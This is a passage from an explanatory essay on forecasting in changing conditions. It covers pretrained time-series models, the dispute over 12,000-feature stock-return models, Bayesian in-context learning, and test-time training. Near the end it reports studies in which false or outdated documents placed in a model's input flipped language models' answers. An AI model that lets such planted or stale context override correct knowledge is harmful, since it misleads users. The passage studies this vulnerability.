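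Training on flu helped much more than general pretraining. PatchTST, trained only on flu data, beat Chronos at every horizon. It also did better one week ahead in regions left out of its training data. Ansari and colleagues found something similar for German rivers, where Chronos-2 was clearly less accurate than a neural network trained on river data until they trained it on that data too.

The winner of this comparison, MultiFoundationCore, is Jafari and colleagues' own model. They tested only earlier versions of Chronos, not Chronos-2 or TimesFM, and left out the recency heuristic.

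They also forecast hospital admissions, for which only about three years of data were available. A tiny neural network with a few recurrent units beat all the larger models that used admissions alone, and its error was 27% lower than PatchTST's. When the models could also use the longer record of doctor visits, MultiFoundationCore came first again, but was only about 5% better than the tiny network. Estimation error probably explains why the larger models did worse.

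Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 against RespiCast, the European forecasting hub whose ensemble had already beaten a recency baseline. With only each country's past figures, Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and better at longer horizons. It improved further when it forecast all the countries together. The test ran from October 2024 to January 2026 and used the figures available at each date, which avoids the revised data that had made Google's COVID-19 forecasts look more accurate than they were.

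Leakage is unlikely to explain Chronos-2's success, because none of the real datasets in its training was about disease and Amazon had already described the model in October 2025. But the researchers ran the test retrospectively, while the hub's teams had to submit their forecasts live.

### Sudden changes and short histories

None of these results directly measures how well pretrained models recover from a structural break, such as a lasting shift in the mean. Fev-bench averages errors over all its test periods, so a few bad months after a break would barely affect the score. One advantage of Chronos-2 over an economic model with a built-in long-run average is that it computes each forecast afresh from its input data. Many of its synthetic training series also had levels that kept moving. But to recover from a break, it still has to give the newest values enough weight, and a high average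 score doesn't guarantee that it does.

Ansari and colleagues use a shop's long closure as an example of a sudden change. From past sales alone, Chronos-2 produces a very wide range of forecasts. When its input also includes a calendar of open and closed days, the range stays narrow during the closure and the forecast rises in time for the reopening. This is useful to a retailer, but someone had to supply the dates. This is a single example, and the closure was scheduled, whereas the stable-world principle is about changes that nobody expects.

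German consumer prices are a better test. Ansari and colleagues forecast prices for 110 product groups from 2021 to 2025, when inflation rose sharply and then fell. When Chronos-2 forecast each group separately, it was only about as accurate as exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. When it forecast related products together, it beat exponential smoothing in most cases, both 3 and 12 months ahead. Perhaps a jump in the price of one food helped it predict the prices of others.

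Simple methods also come closer to pretrained models when series are short. Ansari and colleagues used a third benchmark of 27 tasks, in which the average series has fewer than 300 values. For single-number forecasts, Chronos-2's error was 9% smaller than the classical combination's, and TimesFM 2.5's was 5% smaller. The combination had a higher win rate than seven of the ten pretrained models. Chronos-2's margin over the combination was larger, at about 20%, for quantile forecasts, which estimate the range of likely values.

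Ansari and colleagues advise users with short monthly, quarterly or yearly series to try classical methods as well. They also warn that Chronos-2 gets worse when it has fewer than about ten past values.

On some series, no amount of pretraining can beat the recency heuristic. Suppose each new value equals the last one plus a random step with mean zero and variance σ², and the steps are independent. The heuristic has an expected squared error of σ² one step ahead. Any forecast that differs from the latest value by d has an expected squared error of σ² + d², so a model that extrapolates a trend from chance movements will do worse. Share prices are often close to this case, and fev-bench has no category for financial markets, so its scores are a poor guide to how these models would do there.

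## Do very complex models predict stock returns better?

There is no good evidence that very complex models predict US stock market returns better than simple rules do. The best-known claim that they do comes from a model with 12,000 parameters, but critics have shown that its forecasts are close to a weighted average of the past year's returns. The stock market is a hard test for complex models because its patterns are weak and can disappear. Most teams in the M6 competition did no better there than if they had given every outcome equal odds.

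### The virtue of complexity

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) forecast the market's excess return (its return above the safe interest rate) one month ahead, using data from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 predictors, including dividend yields, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's return. The economists Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch had concluded in 2008 that such predictors would not have helped an investor time the market, but Kelly and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the same predictors.

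Their method expands the predictors into thousands of random Fourier features. The computer draws 15 random weights, adds up the weighted predictors, multiplies the sum by 2, and takes the sine and cosine of the result. If the sum is 0.3, for example, the two features are sin 0.6 = 0.56 and cos 0.6 = 0.83. Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features, S₁ to S₁₂₀₀₀. Each is a different curved function of the same 15 predictors, so a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth relationship between the predictors and the return:

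forecast = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β_P S_P.

Kelly and colleagues define complexity as c = P/T, where P is the number of features and T the number of months used to estimate the weights. In their most extreme case, they estimate 12,000 weights from 12 months of data, so c is 1,000. They re-estimate the weights every month.

Ordinary regression can't do this, because infinitely many sets of weights fit 12 returns perfectly. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

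average squared error in the window + z × (β₁² + β₂² + … + β_P²),

where z is a penalty on large weights. With a single feature whose average square is d², ridge multiplies the ordinary regression weight by d²/(d² + z). If d² is 1, a penalty of 1 halves the weight and a penalty of 999 cuts it to a thousandth. As z approaches zero, ridge regression picks the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, which statisticians call "ridgeless" regression.

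Forecasts are worst when P is about equal to T, because only one set of weights then fits the data perfectly, and those weights may be huge. With more features, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the smallest of them gives less volatile forecasts. Kelly and colleagues prove that when the true relationship is unknown, expected performance keeps improving as P rises beyond T. With the best penalty on large weights, it improves at every level of complexity. They conclude that an analyst should use "the largest approximating model that she can compute".

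The proof assumes a stable world, in which the true weights are unknown but are the same in the estimation and forecast months. The theorem therefore doesn't cover changes in the relationship itself, which are the subject of the stable-world principle. In practice, the only protection against such changes is the short estimation window.

To test the forecasts, Kelly and colleagues simulated an investor who puts more money in the market when the forecast is higher. They measured the results with the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return (the return above the safe rate) divided by its standard deviation. A strategy with an average excess return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. They also reported the out-of-sample R², the percentage by which the forecasts reduce the mean squared error compared with always predicting zero. The table shows some of their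 results.

| Model | Window | R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors, almost no penalty | 12 months | −9,764% | −0.11 |
| 15 predictors, z = 1,000 | 12 months | −3.8% | 0.46 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 12 months | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 15 predictors, z = 1,000 | 120 months | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 120 months | 0.3% | 0.41 |

R² and the Sharpe ratio can disagree because the Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts. If an investor doubles every forecast, she doubles both her returns and her risk, so her Sharpe ratio stays the same. But her squared errors may grow a lot, which would lower R². Kelly and colleagues conclude that R² is a poor guide to whether a forecast makes money.

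An R² of 0.6% is also lower than a constant forecast could have achieved. Over this period the market had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 a year, or 0.15 a month, so a forecaster who knew its average return in advance and predicted it every month would have had an R² of about 2%.

The penalized 15-predictor model had nearly the same Sharpe ratio as the 12,000-feature model with a 12-month window and a higher one with a 120-month window. The case for complexity therefore depends on the information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio but counts only the return that another strategy doesn't explain. With a 12-month window, the complex model had an information ratio of 0.31 relative to holding the market and 0.26 relative to the penalized 15-predictor model, both statistically significant. The complex model's worst monthly loss was also half as large as the simpler model's, and it reduced its investment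 before 14 of the 15 recessions in the period.

The econometrician Francis Diebold (2022) wrote on his blog that he might have thrown the paper away if almost anyone else had written it, but that its claims seemed to be true. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), by the same three researchers, reported similar results for every asset class it studied. Brown's *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (2025) reported that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025.

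### How 12,000 features become a recency rule

The most detailed challenge came from the financial economist Stefan Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. He showed that when a ridgeless regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the window. The weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors were to the current ones, not on the returns themselves.

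With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

k = exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between the two months' predictor values. Identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different months have a similarity close to 0. If **k** is the list of similarities between now and each past month, and **K** is the table of similarities among the past months, then the weights are **k** × **K**⁻¹. Multiplying by the inverse of **K** corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical past months don't count twice.

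Suppose the window has only three months. Most of the predictors, such as dividend yields, change slowly, so months that are closer in time are more alike. Let the squared distance be 0.6 between predictors one month apart, 0.7 for two months and 0.8 for three. The similarities to the present are then 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. After the correction for overlap, the weights are 0.23 on the latest return, 0.15 on the one before and 0.10 on the oldest. If those returns were 3%, 1% and −2%, the forecast is

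0.23 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.64%.

This is a momentum rule, which invests more after the market has risen and gives recent months the most weight.

If the predictors become more volatile and all the squared distances double, the similarities fall to 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04 and the weights to 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, so the same returns give a forecast of only about 0.2%. The investor still follows the momentum rule but invests less. Nagel calls this volatility-timed momentum. It also explains the retreat before recessions, since predictors tend to become more volatile around then.

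Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window, which changes the formula slightly. After Nagel adjusted for this, the forecasts from his similarity formula had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. He then built a simpler rule. It gives the last 12 returns weights of 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. The simple rule had an information ratio of 0.39 relative to the market, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model in his version of the test. Once he controlled for the simple rule's returns, the complex model's information ratio fell to 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

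The complex model might still have learned from the data that momentum is profitable. To check this, Nagel added artificial noise to the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from the returns should have stopped following momentum. The 12,000-feature model kept following it and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. In a second test, he randomly flipped the signs of the month-to-month shocks to the predictors. This destroyed much of the information the predictors could contain about future returns but kept their persistence and changes in volatility. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

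The first test matters most for the stable-world principle. The model re-estimates its weights every month and, like the recency heuristic, follows a shift in the average return. But it can't adapt when the pattern in returns changes from momentum to reversal, because its weights on past returns stay positive whatever those returns were.

Nagel also used Kelly and colleagues' theoretical setting to calculate how much a model could learn from 12 months of data. Twelve observations give information about only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the true weights could vary. Even an investor who had all the right predictors would achieve an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02, far below the actual results. If returns contained no noise, the ratio would be only 0.10. This calculation is less decisive than the two experiments because it assumes 12,000 unrelated predictors that all matter equally.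 The real features come from only 15 variables and overlap heavily, so there may be less to learn.

Nagel does not reject complexity in general. With decades of data, the same method would find past months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed, which is a sensible way to forecast. In related work on choosing among many individual stocks, a 360-month window gave better results than a 12-month one, which suggests that those models do learn from the data. For timing the whole market, 12 months worked best. Together with his two experiments, this suggests that the model had learned little, though by itself it could also mean that older data had become misleading.

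### Is it just the 12-month average?

Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept, the constant term that most regressions include. Guo, Huang and colleagues put it back in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026). Ridge regression doesn't normally penalize the intercept, so as the penalty rises, the weights on the features shrink towards zero and the forecast becomes the average return in the window. Elmore and Strauss (2025) also found that, with a large penalty, the forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the average return of the past 12 months.

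Guo and colleagues argue that the original model, which has no intercept, also timed the market through its correlation with this average. Its features do not average zero within the window, and one that barely changes for 12 months acts like an intercept. When they subtracted each feature's average, the model lost its forecasting power.

The table shows the Sharpe ratios from Guo and colleagues' tests with a 12-month window and a penalty of 1,000.

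| Period | Holding the market | 12-month average | 12,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The complex model did slightly better than the average in the early period, but the difference was not statistically significant. After 1975 the average stopped being useful for timing the market, and the complex model did no better. Something about the market had changed, and the complex model found no new pattern to replace the old one, even with 12,000 features re-estimated every month. Kelly and colleagues also reported that their strategy's average return was about half as large in the second period.

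In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced the features in each window with features from a randomly chosen period, so the features could no longer contain information about the returns. They did this 100 times. The real features gave a lower Sharpe ratio than about two-thirds of the random replacements.

They also explain why forecasts can improve with complexity even when there is nothing to learn. If the features are unrelated to returns and to one another, a ridgeless regression with c above 1 adds

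σ²/(c − 1)

to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The extra error is σ² when c is 2, a tenth of that when c is 11, and about a thousandth when c is 1,000. Each added feature makes the useless weights smaller, so the forecast gets closer to the plain average. A curve that improves as features are added is therefore not evidence that the model has found anything.

Other critics objected to how the results were calculated. Kelly and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,000 sets of random features and averaged the performance figures. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk argued in 2023 that no investor could have earned the resulting Sharpe ratios. Daniel Buncic found in 2025 that performance no longer rises with complexity if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance.

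Real relationships may also change after a model has estimated them, which is the subject of *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025). It notes that the benefits of complexity disappear above a c of about 10 in theory and 50 in practice, so increasing c over most of the range up to 1,000 adds nothing.

### Kelly and Malamud's replies

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, and discuss how complex models learn from small samples and the limits of that learning.

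They reply to Buncic that averaging the forecasts of many small models produces an ensemble that is in effect a complex model. This is a fair point, since 1,000 models with two features each, none of them shared, use 2,000 features in total. But counting ensembles as complex makes the claim harder to test, because the simple alternative is now complex too. In their review, Green and Armstrong instead classed averages of many forecasts as simple.

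In the original paper, Kelly and colleagues had already considered whether their model was only following momentum, and acknowledged that it would be if the predictors hardly moved within a window. But when they removed predictors one at a time, the three that mattered most were the ones that vary most from month to month: the last market return, the return on long-term government bonds, and the difference between corporate and government bond returns. The model also earned significant returns beyond those of a standard 12-month momentum strategy. But Nagel's rule differs from that strategy because it scales positions by the predictors' volatility, so beating standard momentum doesn't rule out his explanation.

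Kelly and Malamud also tested the strategy on artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but contained no information about returns, and it stopped working. Nagel replied that their artificial predictors had constant volatility, which also removed the volatility timing. When he repeated the test with predictors that kept the changes in volatility, the strategy still worked. Nagel's argument is stronger, although the volatility he kept may still have carried some information about future returns.

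The complex model's defenders also describe its behaviour with a simple rule, so the two sides disagree partly about which rule it is. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud think that rules based on predictor volatility summarize the model better than momentum does. One such rule invests in proportion to 1 divided by the average variance of the predictors and ignores past returns. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 from 1931 to 2020, higher than the complex model's.

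It also remains disputed whether the model learned anything beyond such a rule. Nagel's rule left about a third of the complex model's extra return unexplained. That could be chance or a small amount of real learning, and 90 years of monthly returns are too noisy to distinguish the two. At an investment conference in 2026, Kelly, who works at the investment firm AQR, argued again that bigger models are better, as reported in Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*.

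Newer papers are mostly about when complexity helps. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) compares random-feature models with a forecast of zero. It cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that when signals are weak, a ridge regression with very many predictors can beat the zero forecast only if the penalty stays substantial. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) is more favourable to large models. For portfolios of many stocks, it compares a dense model, which uses every feature, with a sparse one, which selects a few from the same list. The sparse model had the higher Sharpe ratio only when the list grew to 2.4 million features per observation, and the long list helped because the model used so few of them.

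### Why parameter count is a poor measure

Statisticians measure effective complexity with effective degrees of freedom, which describe how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the data it learns from. For ridge regression with an intercept, the formula is

EDF = 1 + Σ d_j²/(d_j² + z),

where each d_j² is the variance of the features along one of the independent directions in which they vary. Each fraction is the same shrinkage factor as in the single-feature case. A direction counts as almost a full parameter if its variance is large compared with the penalty, and as almost none if it is small. As Guo and colleagues point out, a model with 15 predictors and no penalty has 16 effective degrees of freedom if there are enough data, while one with 1,000 predictors and an enormous penalty has just one.

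With 12 months of data, the features can vary in at most 11 directions around their average, however many features there are. A model with 12,000 parameters therefore has at most 12 effective degrees of freedom, and the penalty lowers this further. If each feature has a variance of 1, the 11 values of d_j² add up to about 12,000, or 1,090 on average, so a penalty of 1,000 leaves at most about 7. When Guo and colleagues used past data to choose the penalty each month, the median number of effective degrees of freedom was 2.5. In almost half of the months, the chosen penalty was the largest available, which turns the model into the 12-month average.

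The 12,000-feature model is therefore not a good counterexample to the stable-world principle. It performed respectably in an unstable market, at least until the 1970s, but only by acting like a simple rule based on recent data. A defender of the principle could abuse this argument by calling every large model that succeeds "effectively simple". Effective degrees of freedom partly guard against this, because researchers can calculate them from the features and the penalty before they know whether the forecasts were right.

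Effective degrees of freedom don't measure what Castle called adaptability. An average of the last 12 months and an average of the last 90 years both have one effective degree of freedom, but only the first adjusts quickly.

Parameter counts are just as hard to interpret for pretrained models. Chronos-2's 120 million weights stay fixed when it forecasts a new series, so it can't overfit that series by adjusting them. Its forecasts could still respond too strongly to chance patterns in the latest values, or too weakly to a real change, and we can't tell which from the number of weights.

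## How can a model with fixed weights adapt to a changing world?

A model with fixed weights can adapt because its predictions depend on its input as well as its weights. If conditions often change partway through its training sequences, it can learn to treat recent observations as signs of a change and rely less on older ones. This works well when a new change resembles those in the training data but is less reliable otherwise. Developers can also let the model look up current information, or keep adjusting its weights after release.

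### A coin that switches

Suppose a coin has two states. It lands heads with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. After each toss it switches state with probability 0.05, and nobody sees the switch. A forecaster knows these rules but not the starting state, and sees the coin land HHHHTT. How likely is the next toss to land heads?

One answer comes from counting. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, which gives (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.625. A Bayesian instead keeps track of p, the probability that the coin is in its heads-heavy state. She starts with p = 0.5 and takes three steps after each toss:

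1. Revise p by Bayes' rule. After a head, the new p is 0.9p/(0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). After a tail, it is 0.1p/(0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).
2. Allow for a switch, so p becomes 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).
3. Predict heads with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

| Toss | p after seeing the toss | p after a possible switch | Chance of heads next | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
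| H | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.847 | 0.750 |
| H | 0.992 | 0.943 | 0.854 | 0.800 |
| H | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| T | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.609 | 0.714 |
| T | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.257 | 0.625 |

For the last toss, p starts at 0.637. The tail lowers it to 0.0637/(0.0637 + 0.3267) = 0.163. The possible switch raises it to 0.95 × 0.163 + 0.05 × 0.837 = 0.197. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 0.197 + 0.1 × 0.803, or about 0.26.

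After two tails, the Bayesian has almost stopped relying on the four heads, much as the recency heuristic would. But after the first tail she still thinks heads is more likely, because the heads-heavy coin lands tails one time in ten, whereas the recency heuristic would already predict tails.

She adapts because she knows that the coin can switch. A Bayesian who knew the two states but thought the coin always stayed in one of them would put the chance of another head at 0.89, even higher than Laplace's rule does. Laplace's rule is the Bayesian answer for a coin whose chance of heads never changes and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All three forecasters reason correctly from the same tosses and disagree only because they make different assumptions about how the coin behaves.

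### How training produces this behaviour

A model can learn to make the Bayesian's predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose developers train a network on millions of sequences from switching coins. Before each toss, the network gives a probability of heads, and its penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Of the training sequences that begin HHHHTT, about 26% continue with a head. After this beginning, the network's average penalty is 0.57 if it gives heads a probability of 0.26, and 0.85 if it gives 0.625. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, so it moves the prediction towards 0.26.

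The same holds for any mixture of sources. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is

P(next | history) = Σ P(next | s, history) × P(s | history),

where the sum runs over all the sources s in the training data, and

P(s | history) is proportional to P(history | s) × P(s).

P(s) is how often the source appears in training. For the switching coin, each possible schedule of switches counts as a separate source, and the three steps above are a quick way to add them all up. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) set out the proof that no other predictor does as well on average. Researchers call this meta-learning, because training teaches the network how to learn from a new sequence. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a network of any size needs some memory of the sequence to do this. For a language model, that memory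 is the input text.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applied the idea to language models. It treats each document as having a hidden concept that a model must infer to predict the next words. Examples in a prompt help the model infer which concept applies. Prompts look unlike ordinary documents, but the paper proves that predictions still become optimal with enough examples, if each example reveals more about the concept than the unusual format obscures.

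These proofs describe an ideal predictor, which a real network might not match. Genewein and colleagues tested this on sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the chance of a one jumped to a new random value at hidden moments. They compared several kinds of network with exact Bayesian algorithms on 10,000 new sequences. The best-trained networks of every kind came close to the Bayesian optimum, though the simplest kind did slightly worse on one pattern of jumps. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict them, which the recency heuristic cannot do.

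Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, made the task harder by changing the rules for every sequence. Each sequence came from a new system with five hidden states, and the network received the probabilities of switching between them at the start of the sequence. A transformer with 2.7 million weights gave probabilities that differed from the exact Bayesian ones by only about two percentage points on average. An LSTM, an older type of network, failed, although LSTMs had done well in Genewein and colleagues' tests. They may have done well there because the switching rules stayed the same throughout training, so an LSTM could build them into its weights.

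After some kinds of change, a model can do better by reusing old data than by discarding it. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on sequences in which a linear relationship between inputs and outputs changed partway through. In one version, the new relationship was roughly the old one with its sign reversed. A transformer given the time of the change learned to reuse the old data with the sign flipped, keeping information that a method using only recent data would have discarded. It did about as well as the best statistical method for that case.

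### Do language models adapt in this way?

Language models train on text that nobody designed to teach them about coins whose bias changes. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models a written record of 100 coin flips. The chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. The models' predictions followed the change and fitted a Bayesian update in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a discount factor, γ. With γ = 1 the model would weight all flips equally, and with γ = 0 it would use only the last one.

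The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for one version of Google's Gemma to 0.91 for one version of Mistral. Over a long sequence, discounting by γ is exponential smoothing with α = 1 − γ, so these models, trained on text, forecast much as the early winners of forecasting competitions did. But some models forgot far too quickly to estimate a stable coin's odds well. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions had a γ of 0.47. If it used the same γ on a coin that always had a 75% chance of heads, its estimates would typically be off by about 26 percentage points.

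A later test, *BayesBench* (2026), used coins whose bias never changed. It showed models 100 flips one at a time and compared their predictions with exact Bayesian ones. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too close to 0 or 100%, so the larger models were not better calibrated.

Language models predict better when they have more data to work from. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from systems with hidden states, and the models had to infer the rules from the symbols alone. Across 234 settings, their accuracy often approached that of the optimal method, which was given the true rules. In a representative case, they beat the standard algorithm for estimating such systems. They did best when the sequences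 were fairly predictable and the influence of the current state faded quickly. For the switching coin, that influence is multiplied by 0.9 with each toss. In the slowest systems the factor was 0.99, and the models needed much longer sequences. The optimal method also did worse on these systems, so part of the difficulty lies in the task.

In all these systems, the rules for switching stayed the same within a sequence. The models adapted to changes of state, as the Bayesian does with her coin, but the experiments did not test what happens when the rules change.

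### When the kind of change is new

The Bayesian's success with the coin depends on her assumptions. Suppose she had learned from coins that switch once in 1,000 tosses. After HHHHTT she would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.82 instead of 0.26, because two tails by chance would seem more likely than a switch. She would still adjust after a few more tails.

She does worse if the coin begins to alternate, HTHTHT. Alternation is unlikely under any schedule of switches with a 5% rate, so after each flip she thinks a repeat is more likely than a change. Her forecasts settle at a probability of about 31% for the outcome that occurs. She would do better by always answering 50%, and more data doesn't help, because none of the possible worlds she considers has a rule of alternation.

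A pretrained model faces the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference that "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture" (the mixture of tasks in the training data). The model therefore still needs stability, but in the kinds of change rather than in the facts. The coin's chance of heads can change any number of times, as long as it changes in ways that training covered.

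Genewein and colleagues tested their networks on patterns of switching that differed from those in training. The networks were no longer optimal, and some did almost exactly as well as a Bayesian algorithm that still assumed the training patterns. Their predictions also got worse on sequences longer than the 256 steps used in training, but did not collapse.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that models adapt much better to a switch when their training included switches. Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples with a change somewhere between the 10th and the 20th. Just after a change, the error jumped to almost ten times what it would have been with no data, because the model was still applying the old relationship. The model recovered within several examples, about as fast as the Bayesian optimum. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026)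 trained transformers on linear and quadratic functions but never put both in one sequence, then tested them on sequences that changed from one to the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the models predicted the quadratic function, and each extra quadratic example helped less than the one before. Models trained on a random mix of the two functions barely recovered after a long run of linear examples. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the theory.

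Some networks do adapt beyond their training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers could learn a linear rule with ten weights from 50 examples. The weights give each rule a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each model only on rules within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on rules in all directions. The models did well only on the kinds of rules they had trained on when the angle was below about 120°, but did well on all rules when it was larger. With noisy data, the threshold rose to about 135°.

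The successful models outperformed the ideal Bayesian for their training data, which assigns zero probability to rules outside the training range and so can never infer one. Imperfect training had left the models with a more general method. However, they had to train on nearly all directions before they could handle the rest. Most directions in ten dimensions lie near the sphere's equator, so the region within 120° of the pole contains about 94% of them, and the region within 135° contains over 99%. Models trained within 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, had partial success outside it. All the new rules were also still linear.

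Another network extended a pattern it had never trained on. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* describes a model trained on points that form a face without a mouth. When its input contained points along a smile, it generated more points on the same curve. The input showed the new pattern directly, but the first few observations after a sudden change in the world may provide much less information about the new pattern.

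Tests on new tasks can also make models look more adaptable than they are. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a model can do well on an unfamiliar but stable task and still fail when conditions change midway. A longer history nearly always provides more evidence on a stable task, but after a change, part of that history is misleading, though it may become useful again if the old conditions return. They recommend measuring how quickly a model recovers after a change, which average scores can hide.

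### Looking things up

A coin's tosses reveal a switch, but many changes leave no trace in a model's input. A language model that finished training in February can't infer from a user's question that a company replaced its chief executive in June. *Retrieved but Not Read*, from October 2026, tested models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, in areas such as medicine regulation, finance and sport. Without a search tool, one recent model correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions (23%).

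Retrieval can close this gap by putting the new fact into the input. Information about an upcoming change also helps. Dudley and colleagues used a pretrained model to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy. All versions were given the direction of the expected change, a rise or a fall, but only some were given the timing of the policy change. For forecasts that were made shortly before the policy change and extended past it, errors were about 25% lower with the timing than without it. This advantage faded once the data began to reflect the new policy.

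Retrieval also creates a new problem. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the fact may have changed, or the document may be wrong. Suppose 15% of companies have replaced their chief executive since training, and 2% of documents name the wrong person. If a document names someone new, the probability that the company has a new chief executive is

0.15 × 0.98/(0.15 × 0.98 + 0.85 × 0.02) = 0.90,

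so the model should accept the new name. The director of an old film doesn't change. If the model's memory of such facts is wrong one time in 1,000, the same calculation gives a document that contradicts it only a 5% chance of being right.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested models on 450 facts of the second kind, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a sentence that stated a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. Telling the models to use their own knowledge lowered acceptance much further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model. This drop affects how to interpret the first result, because a model may reasonably take a statement in the prompt as something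 the user wants it to assume.

After giving their own answers, the models were less likely to change them when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer on 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the most famous. How often people had edited a subject's database entry made no difference, although for films and books such edits rarely mean that the facts have changed. If fame has the same effect when facts do change, models will be slowest to update claims that appeared very often in the training data and have since become false, such as who leads a large country.

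A document can also be out of date when the model's memory is correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning*, a study from September 2026, collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. Outdated documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's on questions the models had answered correctly without help. With instructions to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time, so they readily accepted new information but had trouble judging whether it still applied. Adding dates helped only modestly, but the larger models switched to the right answer almost every time when the prompt specified when the old advice had stopped applying.

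Search tools don't solve this problem. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that search tools returned outdated documents more than half the time. Tools that were better at finding relevant documents also returned more outdated ones, since an old page about a tax rate is as relevant to a question about that rate as a new one. A model therefore has to estimate how quickly different kinds of facts go out of date, and it can only have learned this from earlier changes.

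### Changing the weights after release

Developers can also let a model's weights change while people use it. In test-time training, the model takes small training steps on its current input before it predicts what comes next. Exponential smoothing is the simplest case, if we treat the level as the model's only weight and each update as a training step. A large model adjusts millions of weights at each step, but as in smoothing, larger steps help it adapt faster but also make it more sensitive to noise.

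*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, from December 2025, applies this to a language model that keeps learning from the text it reads. The model predicts each next word and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, so the weights hold a compressed version of the text. Because ordinary training steps might not help much after so little reading, the developers first use meta-learning to find starting weights from which these steps work well. The new model takes the same time per word however much it has read, whereas a standard transformer slows down as the text grows because it has to look back over the whole text for each new word. On a text of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the new model was 2.7 times faster. It also predicted long texts better.

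That tests the model's memory for long texts and doesn't show how it would respond to a changed world. The starting weights also come from training on past texts, so the model has learned how to learn from texts like those. Test-time training therefore doesn't fully escape the limit on in-context learning, though repeated steps could in principle move the weights far from where they started.

In continual learning, the updates are permanent. This lets a model learn more than its input can hold, but new training can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rød and colleagues saw this in a small-scale experiment. The transformers that recovered fastest from a change to quadratic functions had trained on linear functions first and then on quadratic ones, but they had also become noticeably worse at linear functions. If old conditions return, as winter flu does,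 a model that has overwritten what it learned about them must learn it again. A model that adapts only through its input avoids this because its original weights don't change.

### Does updating only chase a moving target?

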